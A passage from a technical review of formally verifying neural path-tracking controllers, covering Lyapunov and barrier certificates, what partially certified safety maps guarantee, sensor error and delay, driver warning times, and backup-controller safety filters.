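The new condition certified a larger set in about the same time when applied to a path-tracking controller and Lyapunov function trained with the code of Wu and colleagues. It matters more for harder systems, such as a simulated drone with six state variables. Training under the older rule always left states that violated the decrease condition, because V had to decrease even in parts of the box from which the drone could not recover.

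Yang and colleagues also found a mistake in the code that Wu and colleagues used for a different six-variable aircraft. The check should have excluded only a small zone around the target, but the code excluded every state in which any one variable was close to its target value. The verifier worked properly on the wrong region, and its output did not reveal the mistake. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues could not complete the training for that aircraft with the corrected version.

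### Checking cell by cell and expanding ring by ring

Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the circular benchmark to compare different forms of V. They first train the controller to imitate a linear one, then train V for that controller, and finally train both together. At first, the box of states they check covers distance errors up to 3 m and heading errors up to 3 radians in either direction.

They divide the box into cells and, for each cell, look for the largest possible value of V(x_next) − V(x). If the largest value is negative, V falls from every state in the cell. The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables describe the ReLU units. Suppose a unit's input z lies between −m and M. Its output y satisfies

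y = z + s, 0 ≤ y ≤ M·a, 0 ≤ s ≤ m(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

If a = 1, then s = 0 and the output equals the input. If a = 0, the output is 0. The program therefore represents each unit exactly, whereas linear bounds only enclose it. The sines and cosines in the car's equations do not fit this format, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace them in each cell with linear bounds from α,β-CROWN. As in the barrier checks, loose bounds can leave a cell undecided.

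Once every cell has passed, they compute the threshold for V as Wu and colleagues do. In one step, the car moves at most 0.1 m and its heading error changes by at most 0.1 radians, so a strip 0.1 wide around the box contains every state outside the box that the car could reach in one step from inside it. The certified set contains the states in the box where V is below its minimum over that strip.

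Their new step expands the box without retraining. They check the ring of states just outside it, then the next ring, and so on until a ring fails or the box reaches 9 m and 9 radians. The table gives averages over five training runs, and the initial box was certified in all five.

| Form of V | Area before expansion | Area after expansion | Final half-width of the box | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
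| PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 156 s |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 135 s |
| Convex network | 9.3 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 156 s |
| Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 6.4 | 73 s |

The PLNet (Polyak-Łojasiewicz network) does best among the neural forms. It computes V as half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network that changes the distance between any two states by a factor between 0.5 and 2. V is therefore positive away from the target and cannot be very steep in one direction and almost flat in another.

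### Why a plain quadratic won

Before the expansion, the PLNet's certified area is 13% larger than the quadratic's. After the expansion, the quadratic's area is 2.3 times as large as the PLNet's. The quadratic also takes half the time and requires training only the controller network.

The quadratic has the larger certified area because more rings passed the check. It fills its box no better than the PLNet does. The quadratic's certified sets are ellipses of a fixed shape, so their area grows with the square of the box's width. Widening the box from 3 to 6.4 multiplies the area by about 4.6, which accounts for the whole increase.

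Ledesma Martin and Pauli take this as a sign that the quadratic generalises better beyond the training region. This is plausible, because a quadratic has the same shape everywhere, while training does not constrain a network's shape far outside its training data. However, they do not report whether V rose somewhere in the rings that failed or whether the bounds were too loose. Training the network on a larger region might also close the gap. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) enlarges the region during training for continuous-time systems.

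Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, also report that verified quadratics performed surprisingly well against more sophisticated methods, although their neural functions still beat other alternatives, such as polynomials. On Ledesma Martin and Pauli's second benchmark, an inverted pendulum, the PLNet's mean area after expansion was 821, compared with 324 for the quadratic. So neural certificates can be worth the effort, but there is little reason to use one for slow driving on a circle, because the car behaves almost like a linear system near the path, and every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function. A car whose tyres are close to their limit would be a better test of whether a network is needed.

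The areas are also a poor measure of lane keeping. If the car has 85 cm to spare on each side, the part of the quadratic's set inside the lane has an area of at most 1.7 × 12.8, or about 22, even if the set includes every heading in its expanded box. In more than half of the 55.8, then, the car is already out of its lane. The box also includes heading errors of 6.4 radians, slightly more than a full turn, and in the model a car that has spun right round is in a different state from one that is pointing along the path. A more useful figure for a road car would be the range of headings from which it returns without leaving the lane.

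The benchmark's physics is at least reasonable, since the sideways acceleration at 2 m/s with the wheels at full lock is about 3.4 m/s², well within the grip of tyres on a dry road. But the certificate covers only this speed and this radius. Reed and colleagues' condition on the steering reserve allows the radius to vary, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli offer nothing comparable.

### The excluded zone around the target

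Near the target, V is almost flat. For a quadratic V, the decrease per step is about a hundred times smaller at 1 cm from the path than at 10 cm, so even slightly loose bounds fail to show it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave a small zone around the target unchecked, as Wu and colleagues did before them. In Wu and colleagues' path-tracking experiment, the zone covers errors below 10 cm and 0.1 radians (about 6°). Reed and colleagues excluded a radius of 0.2, which is large for a car with a 34 cm wheelbase.

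Despite the gap, Wu and colleagues prove that if V falls by at least ζ at every step outside the zone, a car that starts in the certified set reaches the zone within about V(x)/ζ steps, since V would otherwise become negative. The car may leave the zone again, but they also prove that it stays in a somewhat larger set around the target and keeps coming back to the zone if the zone is small enough and the dynamics, the controller and V do not change too abruptly.

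The car may therefore keep weaving slightly forever. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that they have not proved convergence to the target itself. A weave of a few centimetres could annoy passengers but would not take the car out of its lane. Yang and colleagues avoid this gap in the proof by making the verifier split boxes at the target state. This puts the smallest boxes, which have the tightest bounds, where V is flattest.

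### Controllers already trained by reinforcement learning

Most of these methods train the controller and V together, so the controller can change until the proof succeeds. Qin and colleagues instead start with a controller already trained by reinforcement learning. Long, Cortés and Atanasov look for Lyapunov functions for such controllers in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025).

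The value function from reinforcement learning, which predicts the total future cost from each state, is often a promising candidate because it is usually high far from the target and low near it. However, most algorithms discount future costs, and the discounted total can rise for a few steps even when the car is returning to the path. Long and colleagues add a trainable correction to the value function and relax the decrease condition. They require only that a weighted average of the corrected function, V, over the next M steps be lower than its present value. With M = 2 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8, V may go from 1 to 1.5 and then to 0.7, because the weighted average of the last two values is 0.86.

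In a linear example, they calculate how much this helps. The controller is stable whenever the discount factor, which sets the weight of each future step relative to the one before, is above 0.33. The ordinary one-step condition proves stability only above 0.81, while the two-step condition proves it above 0.62.

For controllers that were already trained, Long and colleagues tested the condition only on samples. It held at all 10,000 sampled states of a pendulum and all one million sampled states of a cart with a pole, which is strong evidence but not a proof. They consider formal verification of such controllers, together with learned weights and certificates, too demanding for existing tools. They did not try the method on an already trained path-tracking controller.

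They trained their path-tracking controllers together with V, then fixed the weights and formally verified the controllers. They use the combined condition of Yang and colleagues, extended to M steps, in a box of 3 m and 3 radians.

| Steps in the average (M) | Certified area, path tracking | Certified area, pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 89.6 |

Looking further ahead doubles the area for the pendulum but adds only 10% for path tracking, and verification takes longer because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state. The first row may be more useful to designers of path-tracking certificates. With M = 1 and a quadratic V, the certified area is 21.8, compared with 12.1 for Ledesma Martin and Pauli's quadratic in a box of the same size. The comparison is rough because the controllers and quadratics differ, but much of the gap probably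 comes from allowing the edge of the box to cut off the set. Replacing Ledesma Martin and Pauli's quadratic with the best network raised the area only from 12.1 to 13.6.

With M above 1, the certified set is no longer forward invariant, because V can rise above the threshold for a few steps before it falls. A car could start inside the set, leave it and come back. The verified condition also requires that all of the next M states lie in the box and that at least one of them has a lower V than the starting state. The same argument applies from that state, so the car never leaves the box. Engineers who use this method for lane keeping therefore have to fit the whole box within the lane, not just the certified set.

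## What a region map guarantees and what it leaves open

Each coloured cell on a region map shows whether the car turns back inwards at that point. A safety claim covers a whole drive, and whether these local results are enough to support one depends on where the uncertified cells are and how the car moves between them.

### What certified and uncertified cells prove

If every cell on the safety boundary is certified, L_f B is positive wherever B = 0, and a car that starts with B ≥ 0 never leaves the safe set. This requires the grid to contain the whole boundary. If the safe set extends past a side of the grid, the car can leave through that side, so that side counts as uncertified.

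The set of states where B is positive can have several disconnected parts, and Ren and colleagues note that only one of them needs to meet the barrier conditions. In continuous time, a car's state cannot jump from one part to another, so if the boundary of the part around the path is fully certified, red cells in the other parts do not affect the guarantee for a car that starts near the path.

When part of the boundary is uncertified, a car that leaves the safe set must leave through the uncertified region, because B is rising everywhere else on the boundary. The car is therefore safe until it reaches the uncertified region, but the map does not show whether it ever will.

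A single certified cell proves only that a car on the boundary in that cell initially moves inwards. The car may then cross the set and leave on the other side.

An undecided cell doesn't show whether the set is invariant, but a boundary state with L_f B < 0 proves that it is not. A car that starts at such a state leaves the set at once. Its path traced backwards in time leads into the set, so some cars that start inside also leave there. If L_f B is exactly zero, as at two points of the toy car's disc, the question stays open.

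### A boundary that is 98.6% certified and stops nothing

Take the unit disc as the safe set, with B = 1 − |x|², and let the state move by

x' = −(x − p), with p = (1.001, 0).

Every state moves straight toward the point p, which lies just outside the disc, and its distance to p shrinks by a factor of e each second. A controller with a slight steady bias produces this motion. If the disc had a radius of 1 m, the car would settle 1 mm outside it.

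The Lie derivative is L_f B = 2(|x|² − x · p). At the boundary point at angle φ from the horizontal axis, this is

L_f B = 2(1 − 1.001 cos φ),

which is positive unless φ is within 0.0447 radians (2.6°) of zero. The failing arc is 0.0894 radians long and the whole circle is 2π, so the condition fails on 1.4% of the boundary and holds on 98.6%.

Yet every trajectory leaves the disc through that arc. Even one that starts on the far side, at (−1, 0), leaves after ln 2001 ≈ 7.6 seconds. L_f B is 4.0 at that starting point, so it passes the check by a wider margin than any other point on the boundary. The inward motion that produces this margin carries the state straight across the disc to the arc.

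A smaller disc about the origin doesn't help, because on a circle of radius r the condition fails wherever cos φ ≥ r/1.001, which always includes the point (r, 0).

| Radius of the disc | Share of the boundary where the condition fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.4% |

No other shape inside the disc works either. Every trajectory leaves the disc, so no starting state in it is safe and no part of it is forward invariant. A slightly larger disc, with a radius of 1.002, does work because it contains p and the condition holds on its whole boundary. The controller is therefore safe if the road extends 2 mm beyond the original disc, but if the road ends at the edge of that disc, every car leaves the road.

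### Why ε is not a probability of failure

In the disc example, ε is 1.4% and the probability of eventually leaving is 100%. With different dynamics, the same ε can be almost harmless. Suppose the state moves straight outwards in a patch 0.05 deep just inside the failing arc, and straight towards the centre everywhere else. The condition still fails on 1.4% of the boundary, but only states that start in the patch can leave, and the patch covers about 0.14% of the disc.

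To get a probability, engineers need to know how likely each starting state is, where the closed loop carries each of them, and how long the drive lasts. The probability of failure within T seconds is the probability that the car starts at a state from which it reaches the gap within T seconds. For the original disc, with starting states spread evenly over its area, it is:

| Time | Share of starting states that have left |
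|---|---|
| 5 s | 3% |
| 6 s | 14% |
| 7 s | 56% |
| 7.6 s | practically all |

If all the cars start in the disc at least 0.1 to the left of its centre, none has exited the disc after 7 seconds. The gap is the same in every case.

Mathematicians have studied how a hole's position matters in chaotic systems, where trajectories wander all over the state space. *Where to place a hole to achieve a maximal escape rate* (Bunimovich and Yurchenko, 2008) analyses the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part. If the starting numbers are evenly spread and the hole runs from 0 to ¼, 9.2% of them have never been in the hole after ten steps. With an equally wide hole from ¼ to ½, only 0.3% remain. The first hole catches fewer new numbers because half of those that would land in it at the next step are already in it. *Leaking Chaotic Systems* (2012), a review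 of such problems, reports cases where a hole twice as large as another has a lower escape rate.

These formulas do not apply to a tracking controller, which pulls the car towards the path instead of spreading it over the whole set. Position still matters, and so does the controller. Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained an almost-barrier function for a simulated quadcopter with six state variables and used it to correct the commands of two different controllers. With the same function and the same flaws, 2.3% of the runs became unsafe under one controller and 57.3% under the other.

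Engineers can estimate a failure probability without a map by simulating runs with starting states, roads and disturbances drawn from a realistic distribution. If none of 3,000 independent runs fails, the failure probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, for that distribution and length of run. A map can make this more efficient by showing where to concentrate the runs, provided the engineers correct for the uneven sampling.

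### Recovering a full guarantee

The simplest remedy is to find a smaller level set. If L_f B is positive at every state where B = c, for some c > 0, then the set where B ≥ c is invariant, regardless of how the system behaves between that set and the original boundary. To find such a level, engineers extend the grid check to the interior and look for a value of c whose level set passes only through certified cells.

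The toy car from the first section shows how well this can work. Its steering law is tan δ = −(d + θ), and its safe set is the ellipse d² + dθ + θ² ≤ ½, which extends 82 cm from the path. If the steering is limited to 20°, the condition fails on two arcs of the boundary, where the car is between 9 and 49 cm from the path and points 19° to 38° away from it. These arcs make up about a fifth of the boundary's length, with d in metres and θ in radians. But the condition holds everywhere on the smaller ellipse d² + dθ + θ² = 0.36, which encloses 72% of the original area. A car that starts inside this ellipse stays within 69 cm of the path. Most of the original set therefore has a full guarantee even though ε is near 21% on its boundary, while the disc has no guarantee with ε = 1.4%.

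Removing exactly the states that can reach the gap keeps more of the set. What remains is the largest invariant subset, which includes any smaller level set that works. Tonkens and colleagues, who include Qin and Gao from the path-tracking study, do this on a grid:

1. Store the value of B at each grid point, and mark the points near the boundary that are not already certified.
2. At each marked point, lower the value if it is falling along the motion. Points whose value becomes negative drop out of the safe set.
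3. Mark the points that changed, together with their neighbours, if they are near the new boundary.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Their version assumes the best available command at each state, whereas the update for a fixed controller uses the network's own command. They warn that a certified cell can be removed in a later round, once the removal has spread to its neighbours. In the disc example, the removal would start at (1, 0) and continue until nothing was left. The far side, which is the best-certified part of the boundary, would be removed last.

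They tested the repair on adaptive cruise control, where a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. They started from a correct safe set, distorted its boundary in one area and ran 100 simulations with commands that would cause a failure unless the function corrected them. Before the repair, 51% of the runs failed, and after it none did. The repair took less than 1% of the updates needed to recompute the whole grid.

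For a quadcopter with four state variables, the repair cut the share of unsafe runs from 66.1% to 4.4%, while the share of the grid labelled safe fell from 31.5% to 22.7%. Failures are still possible because the proof covers only the grid points, and with four variables the grid was coarse. To guarantee safety between the points, engineers have to add a margin like the one Robey and colleagues use between samples. Without that margin, the method still makes a bad almost-barrier function much better, but the result is not a certificate.

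Vaisi and colleagues extract an invariant set from the barrier network itself. They work in discrete time. With signs changed to match the convention here, they look for a set of states in which

- B(x_next) ≥ γB(x) at every state, for some positive γ,
- B is non-negative inside and zero on the edge, and
- B is negative at every state outside the set that the car could reach from it in one step.

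The last condition prevents the car from jumping to another island where B is positive but nobody has proved anything. The algorithm first uses CROWN to find boxes where the condition on B(x_next) provably holds, splitting any box whose bounds are too loose. It then follows the flat pieces of the ReLU barrier network outwards from a starting state until it has traced one complete island. If the island lies within the proven boxes and the car cannot jump to another, the island is invariant. Any set the algorithm returns is valid, but it may return none.

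Vaisi and colleagues certified sets for a pendulum and for a bicycle that has to stay upright at 10 m/s, each in under 20 seconds. In both cases the condition on B(x_next) held throughout the specified safe region, so the experiments do not show how much of a region the method can certify when the barrier function fails in places. The proofs also cover only neural networks trained to imitate the two systems from 2,000 samples each, and do not bound how far these networks deviate from the original equations. To use the method, Qin and colleagues would have to replace the tanh units in their barrier network with ReLU units.

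A failing region is sometimes harmless because the car passes through it quickly. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* bases its convergence theorem on this idea. The Lyapunov function can rise for long only if a long stretch of a tube around the trajectory fits inside one failing region, and a small enough region cannot contain it. The theorem requires the state to keep moving and to start slightly inside the outer level, so that the function has room to rise temporarily.

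The volume of the patch matters here, and its share of the boundary can be a poor guide to that volume. In the disc example, |x|² rises throughout the circle whose diameter runs from the origin to p. This circle covers a quarter of the safe set but meets only 1.4% of the boundary. Motion near p is also extremely slow. To apply the theorem, engineers would have to check the whole interior and bound the volume of every failing patch.

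If the car's equations are known, engineers can also use the set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues and continue until there is no gap.

### What a partial map is worth

Qin and colleagues defend the almost-barrier function by arguing that an ordinary barrier check either certifies the whole safe set or fails, and that it nearly always fails for a complicated system. A partial map identifies the small regions where the car may leave the safe set, so engineers can avoid them.

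This is a convincing defence of the map. A failed check of the toy car's ellipse with the 20° limit would yield a single counterexample. The map shows two arcs where the car points away from the path with its wheels at the limit, so the engineers can see that they should choose a smaller ellipse rather than retrain the controller. If the map is correct, it also shows that the car's state cannot leave the ellipse anywhere else.

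The disc and the ellipse contradict Qin and colleagues' claim that ε is a useful metric for analysing safety when it is reasonably small. Ranking the two by ε would favour the disc, from which every trajectory escapes. Avoiding the uncertified region would not help in the disc, because every starting state leads there. The 99.05% they report for the kinematic car could therefore come from a controller that is safe almost everywhere or from one that is safe nowhere. The second is very unlikely, because the car stayed inside the boundary on the evaluation path in their simulations, but this evidence comes from test runs, not from the certificate.

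### Assumptions about how the car moves

Even a fully certified boundary applies only to the closed loop that the engineers analysed. Each of the following assumptions can fail on the road, and most failures produce recognisable signs.

Qin and colleagues estimate the car's motion from short simulated steps, so the estimate can miss an outward motion inside a certified cell. A single run in the same simulator that crosses the boundary outwards through a certified cell disproves the certificate for that cell. Engineers can look for such a run by starting many runs on the certified part of the boundary. Qin and colleagues counted how often cars left the set but did not report which cells they left through.

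In the dynamic model and TORCS, B depends only on the distance and heading errors. The set B ≥ 0 therefore places no limit on forward speed, sideways speed or yaw rate, and no controller can keep a car inside such a set at every speed. The check covers only a small part of the set, with the speeds filled in from recorded runs. Plotting recorded runs by distance and heading error can expose the problem. If those two numbers determined the motion, two runs could never cross in the plot, because they would have to be identical from the crossing point onwards. If runs do cross, something else affects the motion, such as a speed or the curvature of the road. A full proof would need limits on the missing speeds and a proof that the car never exceeds them.

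The tyre model uses fixed cornering stiffnesses, but a wet road, worn tyres or a heavy load changes how the car responds. The driver would notice, or a data logger would record, that the car turns less than expected for a given steering angle and takes longer to return to the path. Whether the certificate still holds depends on how far L_f B was above zero.

For the toy car with unlimited steering, this can be worked out. Suppose the real turning rate differs from the model's by v·e, where e may vary from moment to moment. On the ellipse, this changes L_f B by at most 1.41v|e|. Without the disturbance L_f B is at least 0.45v, so the guarantee survives as long as |e| is no more than 0.31. Several kinds of error fit into this allowance:

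| Departure from the model | Largest size that the toy certificate tolerates |
|---|---|
| Tyres turn the car less than the model predicts | 38% less |
| Error in the measured distance from the path | 31 cm |
| Delay between measurement and steering | 20 cm of travel |
| Bend in a path assumed to be straight | radius of 4 m |

Each row assumes that there are no other errors. The errors share one allowance, so a car with a 25 cm measurement error has little left for delay or bends. The second row also requires wheels that can turn to 48° instead of 40°. Publishing the smallest value of L_f B with the map would let readers do this calculation for the real controller, which they can't do from a percentage alone.

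### Sensor error, delay and bends

A barrier certificate usually assumes that the controller receives the car's exact state. In practice it receives an estimate, so the closed loop becomes x' = f(x, g(x + e)), where e is the estimation error. A constant error makes the car settle on a line beside the path while its own instruments show it on the path, so detecting the failure requires an independent measurement.

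In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the error in the state estimate takes the worst value within a known limit at every moment. They work backwards from the failure states to find every starting state from which some sequence of errors causes a failure. For a neural controller, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network could give for any estimate within the limit.

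One of Lin and colleagues' tests uses a taxiing aircraft much like the one that Katz and colleagues studied. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its distance and heading errors from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues took their limits on the network's estimation errors from a set of test images. With limits covering 99.68% of the observed errors, they proved the aircraft safe from a start on the centre line. With limits covering 99.7%, the steering formula was unsafe with the same two constants, although other choices of the constants remained safe.

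Like 1 − ε, the 99.68% is not a probability of safety. About one image in 300 has an error beyond the limit, which at ten images a second would mean one roughly every half minute if the errors were independent. A single bad image rarely matters, because the proof allows for the worst error at every moment, and an aircraft normally encounters far less error than that. A long run of bad images, caused by low sun or a dirty lens for instance, is a more realistic danger, and the percentage does not measure how likely that is.

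Random testing can easily miss such cases. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover steering around obstacles, with 10,000 runs of random errors from each starting state. The simulations missed many states from which the worst-case analysis found a collision, because random errors tend to cancel out, while the dangerous ones all push in the same direction.

Some barrier functions account for sensor error by requiring a larger L_f B. Lin and colleagues point out that one may not exist if the error is too large. The toy certificate has the same limitation, since a 40 cm error exceeds its allowance.

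Delay has a similar effect, because the controller responds to where the car was a moment ago. In the toy car's ellipse, d + θ changes by at most 1.55 per metre travelled, so the allowance of 0.31 covers 20 cm of travel. The car covers that distance in a tenth of a second at 2 m/s and a hundredth at 20 m/s, so even a short delay rules out the absurd guarantee at 200 m/s. The car must also have been inside the ellipse throughout the delay before the guarantee starts. Holding each command until the next one is ready has the same effect as delay, because the command gets older while it is held. In a real car, too much delay usually causes weaving that gets worse with speed.

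The same distance and heading errors require different steering on a straight road and in a curve. If the controller does not compensate, the car runs wide on every bend. On a bend with a radius of 4 m, the toy car settles 24 cm outside the path. Qin and colleagues trained and evaluated their controllers on different tracks, but B has no input for curvature, so the map holds only for the curvatures at which the motion was sampled. To cover a range of bends, the check must treat curvature as another uncertain quantity and bound L_f B over the whole range of curvatures, which gives a smaller certified region for roads with sharper bends.

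### Obstacles

The tracking certificate guarantees that the car stays within 82 cm of the path, but not that this area is free of obstacles. The car could hit something 50 cm from the path and the certificate would still be true. Normally the planner moves the path to avoid the obstacle. The certificate then applies to the new path, provided the car starts inside the safe set around it and the path curves no more sharply than the proof allows.

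If the path cannot move, the safe set has to change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the old controller and certificate and make repairs only inside a box around the new obstacle. They first adjust only the last layer of a copy of the barrier network by solving a linear program, which takes seconds. If that fails, they also adjust the controller inside the box. If that fails too, they retrain both networks there.

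Two valid certificates for adjacent regions do not guarantee safety across both, because the car might cross from one region into the other at a state that the second certificate does not cover. Lv and colleagues therefore also check that every state at which the car can enter the box is on the safe side of the new barrier function, and that every state at which it can leave is on the safe side of the old one.

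They tested this on four standard control problems, none of them involving a road vehicle, and added five obstacles to each. The repair succeeded every time, while retraining from scratch usually failed to finish within two hours. Most repairs took between 10 and 90 seconds, but the first one for a pendulum took more than 15 minutes. Repair is therefore fast enough to account for a concrete barrier that will stay beside the road for a month, but far too slow to respond to a pedestrian.

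## Using certified regions while the car is driving

Engineers map the certified and uncertified regions before the car sets off. During the drive, software can use the certified region to warn a human driver, or to replace commands that would take the car outside it. Software can also verify the certificate as the car moves, checking only the area around its current state instead of using a full map. The choice depends mainly on how many seconds remain before the car could reach an uncertified state, and on whether a second controller with its own certificate is ready to take over.

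### Warning the driver

Qin and colleagues propose a monitor that alerts a human before the car can reach the uncertified part of the safety boundary. The monitor works backwards from that part, finding the states from which the car could reach it in one time step, then the states that could lead to those, and so on for 50 steps, assuming the worst curvature the road could have. In their example, they colour the states on a level set inside the safe set red if the car could reach the uncertified region from them within 50 steps, and green otherwise. Green means the car is safe for those 50 steps only, and only if the model of its motion is right.

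The toy car shows why the curvature assumption matters. With its steering limited to 20°, the car can leave its ellipse through two arcs. On a straight path, a car that starts inside the ellipse and later leaves it does so within 1.2 m of travel, or 0.6 s at 2 m/s. Even a perfect monitor can therefore give at most 0.6 s of warning, and extending its window from one second to ten would not flag any more states. To warn earlier, the monitor has to allow for possible bends ahead, so some warnings will be for bends that aren't there. A car with a reliable map could use the actual curvature ahead and avoid many of these false alarms.

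Qin and colleagues do not state how long a step lasts, so the table converts their 50 steps into seconds for three plausible step durations. The shortest is the time step of the TORCS simulator, and the middle one is the interval in the circular path-tracking benchmark.

| Assumed step | Warning from 50 steps | Distance covered at 20 m/s | Steps needed for 2.72 s | Steps needed for 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
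| 20 ms | 1 s | 20 m | 136 | 500 |
| 50 ms | 2.5 s | 50 m | 55 | 200 |
| 100 ms | 5 s | 100 m | 28 | 100 |

The 2.72 s is an average human takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. The times run from the alert, or from the hazard itself, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives 2.72 s as the mean of a collection of 520 such times. With 20 ms steps, the monitor's warning time would run out before a typical driver had touched the controls.

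The averages behind that figure range from under a second to almost 20 seconds, but the long ones do not show that drivers need that much time. In the slowest experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent and when the alert is a sound or a vibration, and more slowly when they are holding a device or looking away from the road. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%.

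A driver who has touched the wheel still has to correct the car's course. Liang and colleagues found total warning times of 5 to 15 s in the literature, which leave an average of 6 s after the driver's first input. Adding these 6 s to the takeover time gives almost 9 s, or more than 430 steps of 20 ms. Some drivers need much longer than the average, so a warning designed for the average driver comes too late for them. But if a warning comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

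Recordings from real roads also show that danger can keep growing after the handover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing in on the one ahead. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road throughout, and in most takeovers with braking or steering, they had acted before the system switched off. The data concern braking behind another car, so they don't show how long drivers take to steer back to a path, but there is little reason to expect this steering correction to be instant.

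Existing cars can give less than a second's notice when they drift. In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over 0.56 s and 0.47 s before they left their lane. A reachability monitor would have to warn the driver much earlier to be useful, and it probably can't do so for a car that is already sliding. It is better suited to problems that are visible from far away, such as a bend sharper than any in the certified range. To give ten seconds' notice at 20 m/s, it would have to recognise the bend from 200 m away.

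The UN regulation on automated lane keeping also uses 10 seconds. As quoted in the UK Government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021), the regulation allows the car to begin an emergency stop no earlier than 10 s after an unanswered takeover request, or immediately after a severe failure. Ten seconds may be too short for some people. The Institute of Transport Administration's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025) describes a simulator study in which some of the 97 participants took longer. Phone users took over faster than others but did not always understand what to do next.

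The car must keep itself on the road during those ten seconds, and a driverless car has nobody to warn, so cars need an automatic response as well as a warning. Driverless cars are getting closer to general approval, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

### Overriding the controller

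A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the steering and replaces any that would take the car out of the certified set. The barrier function of Qin and colleagues is specific to the neural controller, so it provides no replacement command when that controller steers towards the gap. Clement and colleagues instead certify a simple backup controller and let any other controller drive as long as the backup could still take over safely.

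Their certificate is a network V that approximates the worst violation of the safety limits on the run from each state, much like the road-based labels of So and colleagues. States with V(x) ≤ 0 count as safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the theory of this function. A trained network avoids solving its equations on a grid but may be wrong, so it has to pass two checks at every state x with V(x) ≤ 0:

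- The state x is within the safety limits.
- If the backup controller drives for one step, V(x_next) ≤ 0.

The backup controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, a formula that multiplies the current errors by fixed constants to get a steering command, capped at the steering limit. It steers towards the middle of the free corridor. At every step the filter does the following:

1. Take the command that the main controller proposes.
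2. Use the model of the car to predict the next state under that command.
3. If V is at most zero there, execute the command.
4. Otherwise, execute the backup controller's command.

A car that starts in the certified set therefore stays in it. The filter accepts a proposed command only if it computes that the next state is in the set. If it rejects the command, the second check guarantees that the backup controller keeps the car in the set. Neither step depends on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain a learned path tracker without verifying it again. The filter also needs little computation, because it only evaluates the model, the backup controller and a network with two layers of 32 units.

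### Training on whole violating regions

The method that Clement and colleagues improve on uses gradient search to look for violations, but the search can miss a violating region far from its starting point. When the search finds nothing, the method calls an exact but slow verifier, which returns one violating state, and the cycle repeats.

Clement and colleagues replace the gradient search with an estimate of where all the violating states are. They sample states from the whole state space, label each by whether V breaks a condition there, and train randomised decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the space into boxes. Together, the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating should, with high confidence, cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95%. The researchers then draw many states from these boxes, discard any that violate no condition, and train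 V on the rest. If too few remain, they also search near known violations.

After several rounds with no new violations, a mixed-integer program checks both conditions over the whole state space. It represents every ReLU unit exactly, as in the Lyapunov checks of Ledesma Martin and Pauli. If it finds a violating state, training resumes with that state included. The guarantee depends only on this final check, so errors in the decision trees do not affect it.

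The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over three training runs. The certified share is the percentage of safe states that V places in the certified set. A state is safe if the backup controller, starting from it, keeps the car within the limits for 100 simulated steps.

| System | State variables | Gradient search: certified share | Time | Region search: certified share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
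| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer car | 4 | none | timed out | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

The gain over the gradient method is mostly in computation time. The certified set is clearly larger only for the robot arm. It is slightly smaller for the cart with a pole, which Clement and colleagues attribute to curved violating regions that boxes fit badly. The sets can't be compared for the car, because the gradient method failed to produce a certificate within 150 minutes.

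On the pendulum, drawing states at random from the whole space took about a quarter more training rounds than the region search. On the robot arm, random sampling did not produce a certificate in 5,000 rounds, while the region search produced one in about 2,100. So the region search matters most when violations occupy a small part of a large space, as they would in a realistic car model.

### What the certificate assumes about the car

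RoboRacer is a racing car at one-tenth scale. Its certificate uses four variables: the distance error d, the heading error θ, and the free room to the left and right of the path. The model is

d' = θ
θ' = u

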